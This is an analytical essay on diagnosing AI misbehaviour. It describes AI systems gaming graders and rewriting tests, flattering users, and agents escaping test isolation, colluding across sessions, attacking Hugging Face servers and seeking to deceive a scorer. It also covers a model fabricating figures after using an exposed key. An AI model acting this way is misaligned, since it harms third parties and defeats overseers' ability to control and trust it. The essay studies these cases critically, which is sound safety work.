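where $F_i$ is the setting of feature $i$, $c_i$ its effect, and $b$ a baseline for each model and environment. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal or a goal conflict multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. That would raise a 10% rate to about 14%.

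They also asked how much of the behaviour the strategic features explain as a group. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the improvement in the model's fit from adding the strategic features, the non-strategic features, and all twelve. The strategic share is

$$\frac{A - B + C}{2C}.$$

For example, improvements of 60, 50 and 100 would give a share of 55%. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and it didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. The share depends heavily on which twelve features the researchers picked, so the individual effects are more useful.

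The most interesting result for someone looking for drives is that whether an action would work had only a small effect on the models' behaviour. A system that steers towards an outcome should be less likely to take actions that can't bring it about. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' unsanctioned behaviour. They also note that their scenarios signalled whether an action would work more subtly than they signalled threats or goal conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs. They don't know whether the models noticed the subtler signals.

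The large effect of goal conflict also has a harmless explanation in at least one environment, where a user asks an assistant to send an email about an urgent purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which the researchers counted as a failure because time was short. Stopping to ask about a tense situation is different from sabotaging a purchase, but both would raise the failure rate.

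UK AISI's summary goes further, concluding that earlier examples of such behaviour are partly a sign of genuine misalignment. The paper itself doesn't call the behaviour misaligned or claim to have identified the models' beliefs or aims. That caution seems right, since the experiment measures which features change behaviour but can't establish why they do.

The study also describes a problem that can mislead anyone running the shift or obstacle test. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first scenarios, so they modified the scenarios until it appeared. Suppose the company rewrites a ticket 50 times before the agent closes it early, then removes an angry sentence and finds that the agent no longer does so. The anger may not have caused the early closure, because almost any change to that wording could have prevented it. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues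 tested each modification on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. They had still tuned their scenarios to produce failures, and some models' reasoning included statements that they were being tested, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Does the system fail the same way each time?

Repeating the same task many times also provides evidence. A system with a drive should keep reaching the same outcome, even if it takes different routes. If the outcome differs on every run, the system probably isn't pursuing any particular outcome.

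Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, where the errors are pure scatter. In the study, the researchers kept each model fixed and sampled it at least 30 times on nearly every task.

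In a test where a ticket should stay open, each run can be scored 0 if the agent leaves it open and 1 if the agent closes it. An agent that closes it in 90 of 100 runs has an average score of 0.9, a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09. Its error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, 0.90, and its incoherence is the variance divided by the error, 0.1. An agent that closes the ticket in only 20 runs has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.8. The first agent looks much more like one with a drive to close tickets.

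For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly use a version of the formula for probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big].$$

Here $y$ puts all its probability on the correct answer, $f$ is the set of probabilities the model gives on one run, and $\bar f$ is their average over runs, calculated from their logarithms. The left side is the average cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the right side is again a bias term plus a variance term.

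In summer 2025, the study tested models that were then at the frontier, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as the open Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice safety questions. Most consistently, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-average reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

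Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

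Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's technical measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The same author acknowledged that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

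This matters for drives because the study didn't measure persistence within one conversation, which is separate from consistency between runs. A chatbot might insist that the year is 2022 in one conversation, insist that it is 2021 in the next, and get it right in a third. Its errors would vary a lot between runs, even though it stuck to its wrong answer throughout each of the first two conversations.

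Rare drives are also easy to miss. In the yes-or-no ticket example, the incoherence is always 1 minus the failure rate. If a trigger sets off a strong drive in 5% of an agent's runs, the agent would have an incoherence of 0.95, the same as an agent that closes one ticket in 20 at random. To tell the two apart, engineers would have to find the trigger and measure the runs that contain it. High variance is therefore evidence against a drive that always operates on a given task, but much weaker evidence against one that depends on context.

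The critics also worried that the paper ignores an AI that deliberately schemes. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, replied in the same discussion that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that its developers didn't want. This is true if the tasks give the schemer a reason to act. A question about chemistry probably doesn't, so low bias on such questions is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

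Bias itself can come from either a faulty reward or a wrongly learned goal. Hägele and colleagues write it as

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}},$$

where $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is the model's average departure from its training objective and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is the training objective's departure from the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation would add to the first term and reward hacking to the second. The researchers believe that their own tasks had no meaningful error in the reward. They expect that where the reward is faulty, the second term could come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models will pursue the faulty objective more reliably. A model that rewrites its tests whenever a grader allows it could therefore be very consistent, and the study's results give little reason to expect otherwise.

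## How do the borderline cases come out?

The engineers in the support-desk example had the old grader, the training tickets and an early checkpoint. After a real incident, that material usually stays inside the company, so outsiders have to apply the five tests to what the company publishes. OpenAI has published a good deal about three incidents: a chatbot that flattered its users, a series of models that kept mentioning goblins, and a group of agents that broke into another company's systems. The fourth case is an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a model a bad objective.

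### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it aimed to please users even when this did them no good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model.

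OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen even if each signal scores the answers as it did before. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. The order flips when the ratings' share passes about 43%. Several changes that each shift the balance slightly could therefore look harmless in separate tests but still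 reverse the order when an update combines them.

So the score test probably gives a yes, which would make the flattery a reward hack. OpenAI has not published the scores of flattering and frank answers to the same prompts, so the evidence is indirect. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who reacted positively. People who liked the model's answers would presumably have given them a thumbs-up, so a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have favoured those answers.

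The same trial helps explain why OpenAI released the model. Its automated evaluations looked good, although none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial liked it. Those users' immediate reactions were close to what the new reward measured, so the trial shared the proxy's flaw and couldn't reveal a gap between the proxy and the intended objective.

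*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. The shift test points away from goal misgeneralisation, because the flattery was obvious within days, in the same kind of conversation that users rate. It did not depend on the move from training on reactions to single answers to months of real use, which is a little like a distribution shift. The short horizon is better described as a fault in the measure, since users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on how an answer feels at the time.

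The flattery covered many subjects, but always in conversation with users, where the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings applied. The breadth test looks at settings where no user rates the output. For example, engineers could have the model mark anonymous essays for a database that no author will see, and check whether it marks more generously than the previous version. OpenAI's two accounts describe no test of this kind, so we can't tell from them whether there was also a broader tendency.

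If the main signal had been holding sycophancy in check, though, the model was already inclined towards it before the update. Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that models trained to be helpful tended to agree with their users, so the update may have released an existing tendency as much as it created a new one. That would fit Steinhardt's warning that further training can remove a limit that earlier training had set.

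It is harder to tell whether the tendency was a drive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a definition in which a sycophantic model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Such a model should change its methods when flattery stops working. If a user said he despised compliments and wanted his business plan criticised harshly, the model would do so, perhaps more harshly than the plan deserved. A model with only a habit of flattering would keep praising the plan. Both would behave the same way with a user who enjoys praise, and most of the examples people shared were of that kind. Changing the system prompt reduced much of the harm, which shows that the behaviour responded to instructions, but either kind of model might respond that way.

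The episode also didn't include a repair in the sense of the fifth test. Going back to an earlier version replaced the model's parameters with older ones, which removed whatever the update had taught it. To learn whether the flattery could persist after its cause was removed, OpenAI would have had to keep the updated model, restore the balance of rewards and train it further. OpenAI did announce that it would revise its feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but neither account reports a retest.

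The most likely explanation for GPT-4o's behaviour is both a flaw in the combined reward and a general tendency to please. The evidence is good for the flaw but weaker for the tendency. I would not call it a drive on this evidence alone, but I can't rule one out.

### The goblins

OpenAI's next case offers much better evidence about how a habit spreads, though it looks trivial by comparison. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models often mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", used a prompt that instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension.

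In November 2025, after users complained that the new model was oddly familiar with them, OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't seem alarming. Mentions of these creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI ran a second analysis. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as any other response. OpenAI argues that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

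The Nerdy prompt explains some of the whimsy, but OpenAI also checked the rewards. It compared the scores of outputs with and without the creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, so the score test gives a fairly clear yes for Nerdy responses. A single mention may do no harm there, and might even be what a user of that personality wants, but the reward tended to score it above an equally playful answer without one.

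The remaining third of the mentions appeared in other responses. The Nerdy reward applied only to training samples with the Nerdy prompt, so it never scored these. Yet when OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. To illustrate with made-up percentages, if goblins doubled from 4% to 8% in Nerdy samples, they also roughly doubled in the others, from 0.05% to 0.1%. Two unrelated causes would be unlikely to produce such similar increases, so it's reasonable to conclude that the habit transferred. A training run without the Nerdy reward would be stronger evidence, because it would show how many goblins appear anyway.

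OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. Reinforcement learning makes the tic more common in the model's outputs. Developers then use some of those outputs as examples of good answers in later fine-tuning, so the model produces the tic even more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

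The goblins therefore clearly pass the breadth test, since the habit appeared where the reward that taught it didn't apply. The shift test is less helpful. Samples without the Nerdy prompt were part of training all along, so the model hadn't moved to new conditions when the goblins spread to them. The case does resemble the CoinRun agent learning to go right, in that the model arguably should have learned "be playful when the prompt asks for it" and instead learned "use creature metaphors". But Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the competent pursuit of some goal, and it's hard to see what goal mentioning a goblin in an answer about tax would serve.

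**Did the habit survive a repair?** GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it did, because the model had started training before OpenAI found the cause. A model trained on the old mixture would be expected to mention goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, which shows that the habit no longer needed the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, but this only stopped people from using the prompt and did not change the model. Separately, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data.

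If a later model stopped mentioning goblins, the reason would still be in some doubt, because OpenAI both corrected the reward and filtered the data, and either change might be responsible. To test whether the habit can sustain itself, one could remove the reward, leave the model's own goblin-filled outputs in the fine-tuning data, and see whether the mentions fell.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction tells the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI found the other creatures by searching the training data, so the list doesn't show that the model switched to raccoons when it was forbidden to mention goblins, which would be a result on the obstacle test.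 A proper test would forbid only goblins and compare how often the model mentioned raccoons before and after.

More mentions of raccoons would still not make this habit much of a drive, because a drive pushes towards an outcome and the goblin metaphors don't. If the presence of a goblin in the answer counted as an outcome, every habit would be a drive towards its own occurrence, and "drive" would mean no more than "tendency". The training loop is a slightly better argument for calling the habit a drive, since each generation's goblin metaphors did make the next generation use more of them. But OpenAI's engineers ran that loop by reusing outputs. The model did nothing to get the metaphors into the data, and would presumably not have responded if someone had taken them out.

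The goblins are therefore a reward hack that became a broad tendency but not a drive. The two are easy to confuse, but a habit can spread across settings and through several generations of a model without steering towards any outcome.

### A model with an objective that researchers put there

In both the GPT-4o and goblin cases, the reward favoured something irrelevant. When the reward comes from a trained model, researchers call this a reward-model bias. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit some such biases and tested it on others it had not been trained to exploit.

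The held-out biases make the design useful because they distinguish between two things a model might learn. Suppose, to invent an example, that reward models favour recipes with unusual ingredients and poems that mention their own rhymes. A model trained only on the recipe bias could learn to use unusual ingredients, or it could learn to write whatever reward models score highly. Its recipes would be the same either way. We would expect it to start writing poems that mention their own rhymes only in the second case, and only if it has also learned that reward models score such poems highly.

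Exploiting an untrained bias would therefore count as a yes on the breadth test if the model did so more often than before the training. Researchers would also need to check that the biases weren't too alike, because a model that learned to put odd ingredients in soups and then put them in cakes has hardly generalised.

The repair test could use the same split between trained and untrained biases. Researchers could penalise the model for exploiting the biases in its training set until it stopped, then check whether it still exploited the others. If it didn't, the penalty would have changed whatever the exploits had in common. If it did, the model would have learned which exploits to avoid but kept the aim behind them.

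The exploits here, however, score well under a biased reward model by construction, and the training aimed to produce them, so there is no accidental failure to diagnose, as there was with the boat in CoastRunners. Even if the model pushed persistently towards high scores, it wouldn't have an unwanted drive in Steinhardt's sense, because people built the behaviour in deliberately. An experiment like this can show what a general reward-seeking objective looks like and how one might detect it, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

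### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most serious case is also the hardest to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

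About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with more safeguards.

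METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents more or less had the answers already, because within hours of starting to communicate they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

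The agents held back because they had wrongly concluded, from a paper about the test, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that search. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An agent could have handed in its flag on the first day and passed, so all this effort did not improve the agents' scores.

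Redwood researcher Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists other reasons agents gave for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials that the group could share. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more than METR does. The difference matters because an agent that only wanted an answer would have had no reason to continue once it had one.

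#### What the rewards explain

The score test gives different results for different parts of the episode. Handing in a flag obtained by cheating is a reward hack, because it would have earned full marks, whereas an honest agent with an impossible task would have got nothing. Breaking into Hugging Face added no marks, so the scorer can explain the break-in only through the agents' false beliefs about the scorer.

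In any case, this was an evaluation, and a model's habits come from its training. OpenAI went back through the training records and found rewards for similar conduct. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's technical report describes another agent that had to give a social-media post a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. It took control of parts of its computer that it wasn't meant to touch, changed the time and was rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the later behaviour, and the increase alone can't establish more than that.

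The penalty for being caught cheating may also have been too small. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report, relays an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a cheat with a 5% chance of passing has an expected mark of 0.05, compared with zero for an honest admission. Training on marks like these would favour cheating on every task that an agent can't solve. The report is third-hand, but the reasoning doesn't depend on details specific to the July test.

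#### New conditions, or familiar ones?

Impossible tasks clearly mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. Some training tasks had also been impossible, by accident, which weakens the evidence for a shift from solvable training tasks to unsolvable test tasks. In May, for instance, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open, and it responded by trying to reach the internet.

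The case for goal misgeneralisation is stronger for the agents' cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the unauthorised messages began as a generalisation from this training. "Cooperate with the agents assigned to your task" and "cooperate with any agent you can reach" earn the same reward when a model can reach only its assigned agents. In the evaluation, agents with quite different tasks could reach one another, so the two rules no longer led to the same behaviour.

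However, OpenAI also found rare cases in training where agents without the official tool had improvised a channel, and training then reinforced this. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly constant during the run, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Behaviour that began as misgeneralisation seems to have started earning reward itself. An agent's cooperation could then reflect a misgeneralised goal from its earlier training and also be a hack under its later rewards, like the quick-ticket agent's closures in its new department.

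#### Determined in general, or determined to do this?

The behaviour passes a version of the obstacle test. In early July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, OpenAI closed the routes to the internet it knew about and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. By 8 July, agents in new runs had set up another board and regained internet access by different means.

This looks like a drive, but an agent that works around every obstacle would do the same. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, which suggests these agents were persistent in general. A commenter on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal account by one of METR's investigators, proposes this simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communication and concealment helped.

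Cotra's own observations are hard to fit into that reading. She reports that agents often helped their "peers" when this did nothing for their own tasks. Some risked failing by running experiments on the scorer so that others might learn from the results. OpenAI likewise describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Omohundro predicts that planning systems will seek such resources, but here the agents sought them for a shared project.

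The sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Agents that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and other agents recruited them by pointing out that they had nothing to lose. METR also notes that training in collaboration could have led agents to treat one another's requests as instructions. Whatever the cause, the behaviour was coherent enough to count as an unwanted drive on the broad usage. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same outcome, a scorer that would accept their cheats, and changed their methods whenever one failed.

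Some agents read the board, described the attack as "clearly unethical" and did not take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, but this overstates the average agent's willingness, since agents that disliked what they saw had less reason to stay. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. A drive that depends on an impossible task and a persuasive crowd would barely show up in an average over all of them.

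The behaviour, if it counts as a drive, also depended on context. OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

#### How far does it extend?

The training incidents involved spreadsheets, a protein database and social media, so models went out of bounds outside hacking tests too. But each incident had a grader, so they can't settle the breadth test. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists other incidents that OpenAI has disclosed. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made some up. This is some evidence of a broader pattern, but different models may have different habits.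 METR's investigation did not cover whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern, or how training had produced it.

Reward-seeking may well be what the incidents have in common. The agents adjusted their behaviour to what they falsely believed a grader would reward. A controlled experiment could test this explanation by having some agents learn that the grader checks only the flag, and others that it also checks the method. If the first group submitted their flags and stopped while the second looked for ways to deceive the grader, beliefs about the grader would explain most of the difference. If both groups kept attacking, something else would have to explain the attacks.

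Claims about the agents' motives warrant some caution. METR had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so it relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that the copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, so their summaries may be too charitable.

#### After the break-in

OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test environments, extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and began expanding its use of graders that reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Of these changes, only the graders address what a model learns. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September another model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and that the new monitoring caught it within 15 minutes.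 This incident is evidence about how well OpenAI's defences work, not about whether OpenAI has fixed the reward.

The research model may never undergo the repair test. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted researchers' access, so METR could study its transcripts but couldn't run it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevents anyone outside OpenAI from retraining a copy with better rewards and seeing which habits remain.

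| | GPT-4o's flattery | The goblins | The model with a planted objective | The Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Probably yes, under the combined reward | Yes, under the Nerdy reward | Yes, by construction | Yes for cheating; the break-in itself earned nothing |
| Shift | No; it appeared in ordinary conversations | No; it spread during training | Doesn't apply, as training aimed for the behaviour | Partly; cooperation spread beyond assigned partners |
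| Breadth | Many subjects, but all in conversation | Yes, where the Nerdy reward didn't apply | Yes, if it exploits untrained biases | Several kinds of task, mostly with graders |
| Obstacle | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Would require blocking one exploit and watching the rest | Yes, but the agents were persistent in general |
| Repair | OpenAI restored an older model | GPT-5.5 began training too early to tell | Would require retraining on the trained biases only | OpenAI locked the model away |
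| Best description | Reward hack, probably with a broader tendency to please | Reward hack that became a broad tendency, not a drive | A deliberate objective, so not an unwanted drive | Reward hacking and a drive, probably with some misgeneralisation |
| Main unknown | Whether it sought approval or only flattered | Whether the habit can outlast its reward | How often ordinary training produces such an objective | Whether beliefs about the scorer explain the persistence |

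## Does reward hacking learned on one task spread to others?

The goblin metaphors spread to answers that the Nerdy reward never scored, and an exploit might spread in a similar way. If the support agent learns from a closure counter to close tickets early, it may also cheat on another job with a crude grader. It might even become dishonest or hostile where cheating earns nothing. Wang and colleagues cite recent evidence that reward hacking is "highly generalizable", which could mean either kind of spread. Several experiments have found hacking on new tasks, mostly ones that resemble the training tasks. Experiments on broader bad behaviour have had conflicting results.

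### Cheating on harmless tasks

In 2025, Taylor and colleagues published School of Reward Hacks, a collection of examples in which an assistant exploits the way harmless tasks are graded. They fine-tuned models on these examples, so the models learned by imitation rather than by earning reward. The models then hacked more on tasks they hadn't seen, including more realistic ones and ones that allowed more serious hacks. Only some of the models also became misaligned in other ways.

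How much this tells us about hacking in general depends on how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), which reuses the collection, counts 973 tasks with both a hacking answer and an honest one, plus 100 coding tasks without an honest answer. The 973 prompts follow templates within 34 classes, and the study found 537 pairs of near-duplicates, each within a single class. A model that trains on most of a class and then hacks on the rest may only have learned to game that kind of task. *Correct, Don't Delete* therefore treats its results on 150 held-out tasks as evidence about tasks like those in training. To test for wider transfer, researchers would have to hold out entire classes.

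Some evidence suggests that hacks on quite different tasks have something in common inside the model. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity while it runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) derived vectors that reduce hacking on coding tasks, then applied them to 400 School of Reward Hacks tasks that involved no code. Hacking fell considerably there too, although the study also used some vectors tailored to the new tasks, which provide little evidence of transfer. Steering towards hacking generally made models lie more, and steering away from it made them more honest.

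However, a shared component could be as simple as a habit of satisfying the literal wording of a marking scheme, rather than a motive.

### From a number puzzle to programming

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested whether reward hacking spreads to other tasks after reinforcement learning. In the training task, a number puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the code that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original puzzle, so the researchers can count hacks exactly.

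Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model rewrote the check so that it always passed. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also tried first fine-tuning models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that were cheats. Several models that hadn't learned to hack before then did so during reinforcement learning, and one reached a hacking rate of over 96%. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked.

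To measure transfer, the researchers gave three of the hacking models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem, but not the rest. A separate language model flagged solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value. One problem was to write a function that finds the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so a model wrote a function that always returns 1.

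Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose after training from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B cheated in 3% of passing solutions after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, the three trained models cheated at rates between 10% and 14%.

These percentages leave out solutions that failed the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues chose this measure so that a model too weak to pass anything wouldn't look honest, but it can also exaggerate a rise in cheating. Suppose a model passes 97 problems honestly and 3 by cheating. If training damages its programming ability and it then passes only 5 honestly and 3 by cheating, its rate rises from 3% to 38% though it cheats no more often. The models did abandon honest solutions on the number puzzle as they learned to hack,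 so a similar loss might explain part of the rise on HumanEval. Also reporting cheats as a share of all attempts would show whether it does.

On the puzzle, the fine-tuned models had learned to rewrite the check, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their solutions. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a disposition to exploit proxy rewards rather than a particular technique. The change rules out mere copying of one trick, but the HumanEval prompt was very similar to the training prompt. Both included a solution file, a test file and a statement that only the test result would count. The models may therefore have learned something narrower than a general disposition, such as "when the tests are visible, do whatever makes them pass". The study leaves open whether hacking would spread beyond code.

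### From programming to flattery

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that reward hacking spread between less similar tasks. They trained a language model, the "Hacker", to get high scores from a fixed reward model while another network, the "Auditor", tried to detect exploits. They trained separate Hackers to game code tests, flatter users or write needlessly long answers, then tested each on all three.

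After training on code gaming, the model gave in to users who disputed a correct answer 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although the training had not rewarded it for agreeing. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of code gaming, from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on all three exploits raised sycophancy further, to 68.9%.

Code and flattery seem to have so little in common that a shared trick is unlikely to explain why the Hackers became more sycophantic. But Beigi and colleagues compared the Hackers with the model before reinforcement learning, and other effects of that training could have caused the change. For example, a model that has become less confident about facts will give in more often when users object. A better comparison would be a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on code but couldn't game the tests.

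The training also rewarded the Hacker for getting past the Auditor, an opponent that training doesn't normally include. Practice at hiding exploits may spread more widely than the exploits themselves.

Beigi and colleagues' results for the Auditor also give some reason to doubt that sycophancy, needlessly long answers and code gaming all come from one general tendency. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected needlessly long answers quite well, and vice versa, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. If all three exploits had a common source, we might expect the Auditor to transfer better to and from code gaming. But the Auditor examines the reward model's internal activity, not the Hacker's, so the Hacker could still have a common tendency that the Auditor can't detect.

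### Hacking again in the same run

A model can also repeat a hack without any training in between. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) describes text-based games with planted exploits. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, guessing a five-letter word each time, and could read files on a simulated computer, including one that contained the answer. Software recorded whether the model opened that file, so the researchers didn't have to rely on another model's judgement.

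GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these ten-game runs. They often needed several games to find the file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this set-up. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which could suggest that the models had changed.

The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, and earlier games affected later ones only because the record of those games was in the prompt. If someone deleted the record and started a new run, the model would be just as likely to hack as it was before the first game. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, training changed the parameters, so the models brought the habit to each new problem even with no earlier hack in the prompt.

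The record of the earlier hack could encourage more hacking in two ways. It shows the model where to find the file containing the answer, which makes the next hack much easier. It also shows an assistant cheating, and a language model tends to continue the patterns in the text it is given. Researchers could separate these effects by telling a model where the file is without showing it an earlier hack. If the model opened the file just as often, knowing the location would be enough to explain the repeated hacking.

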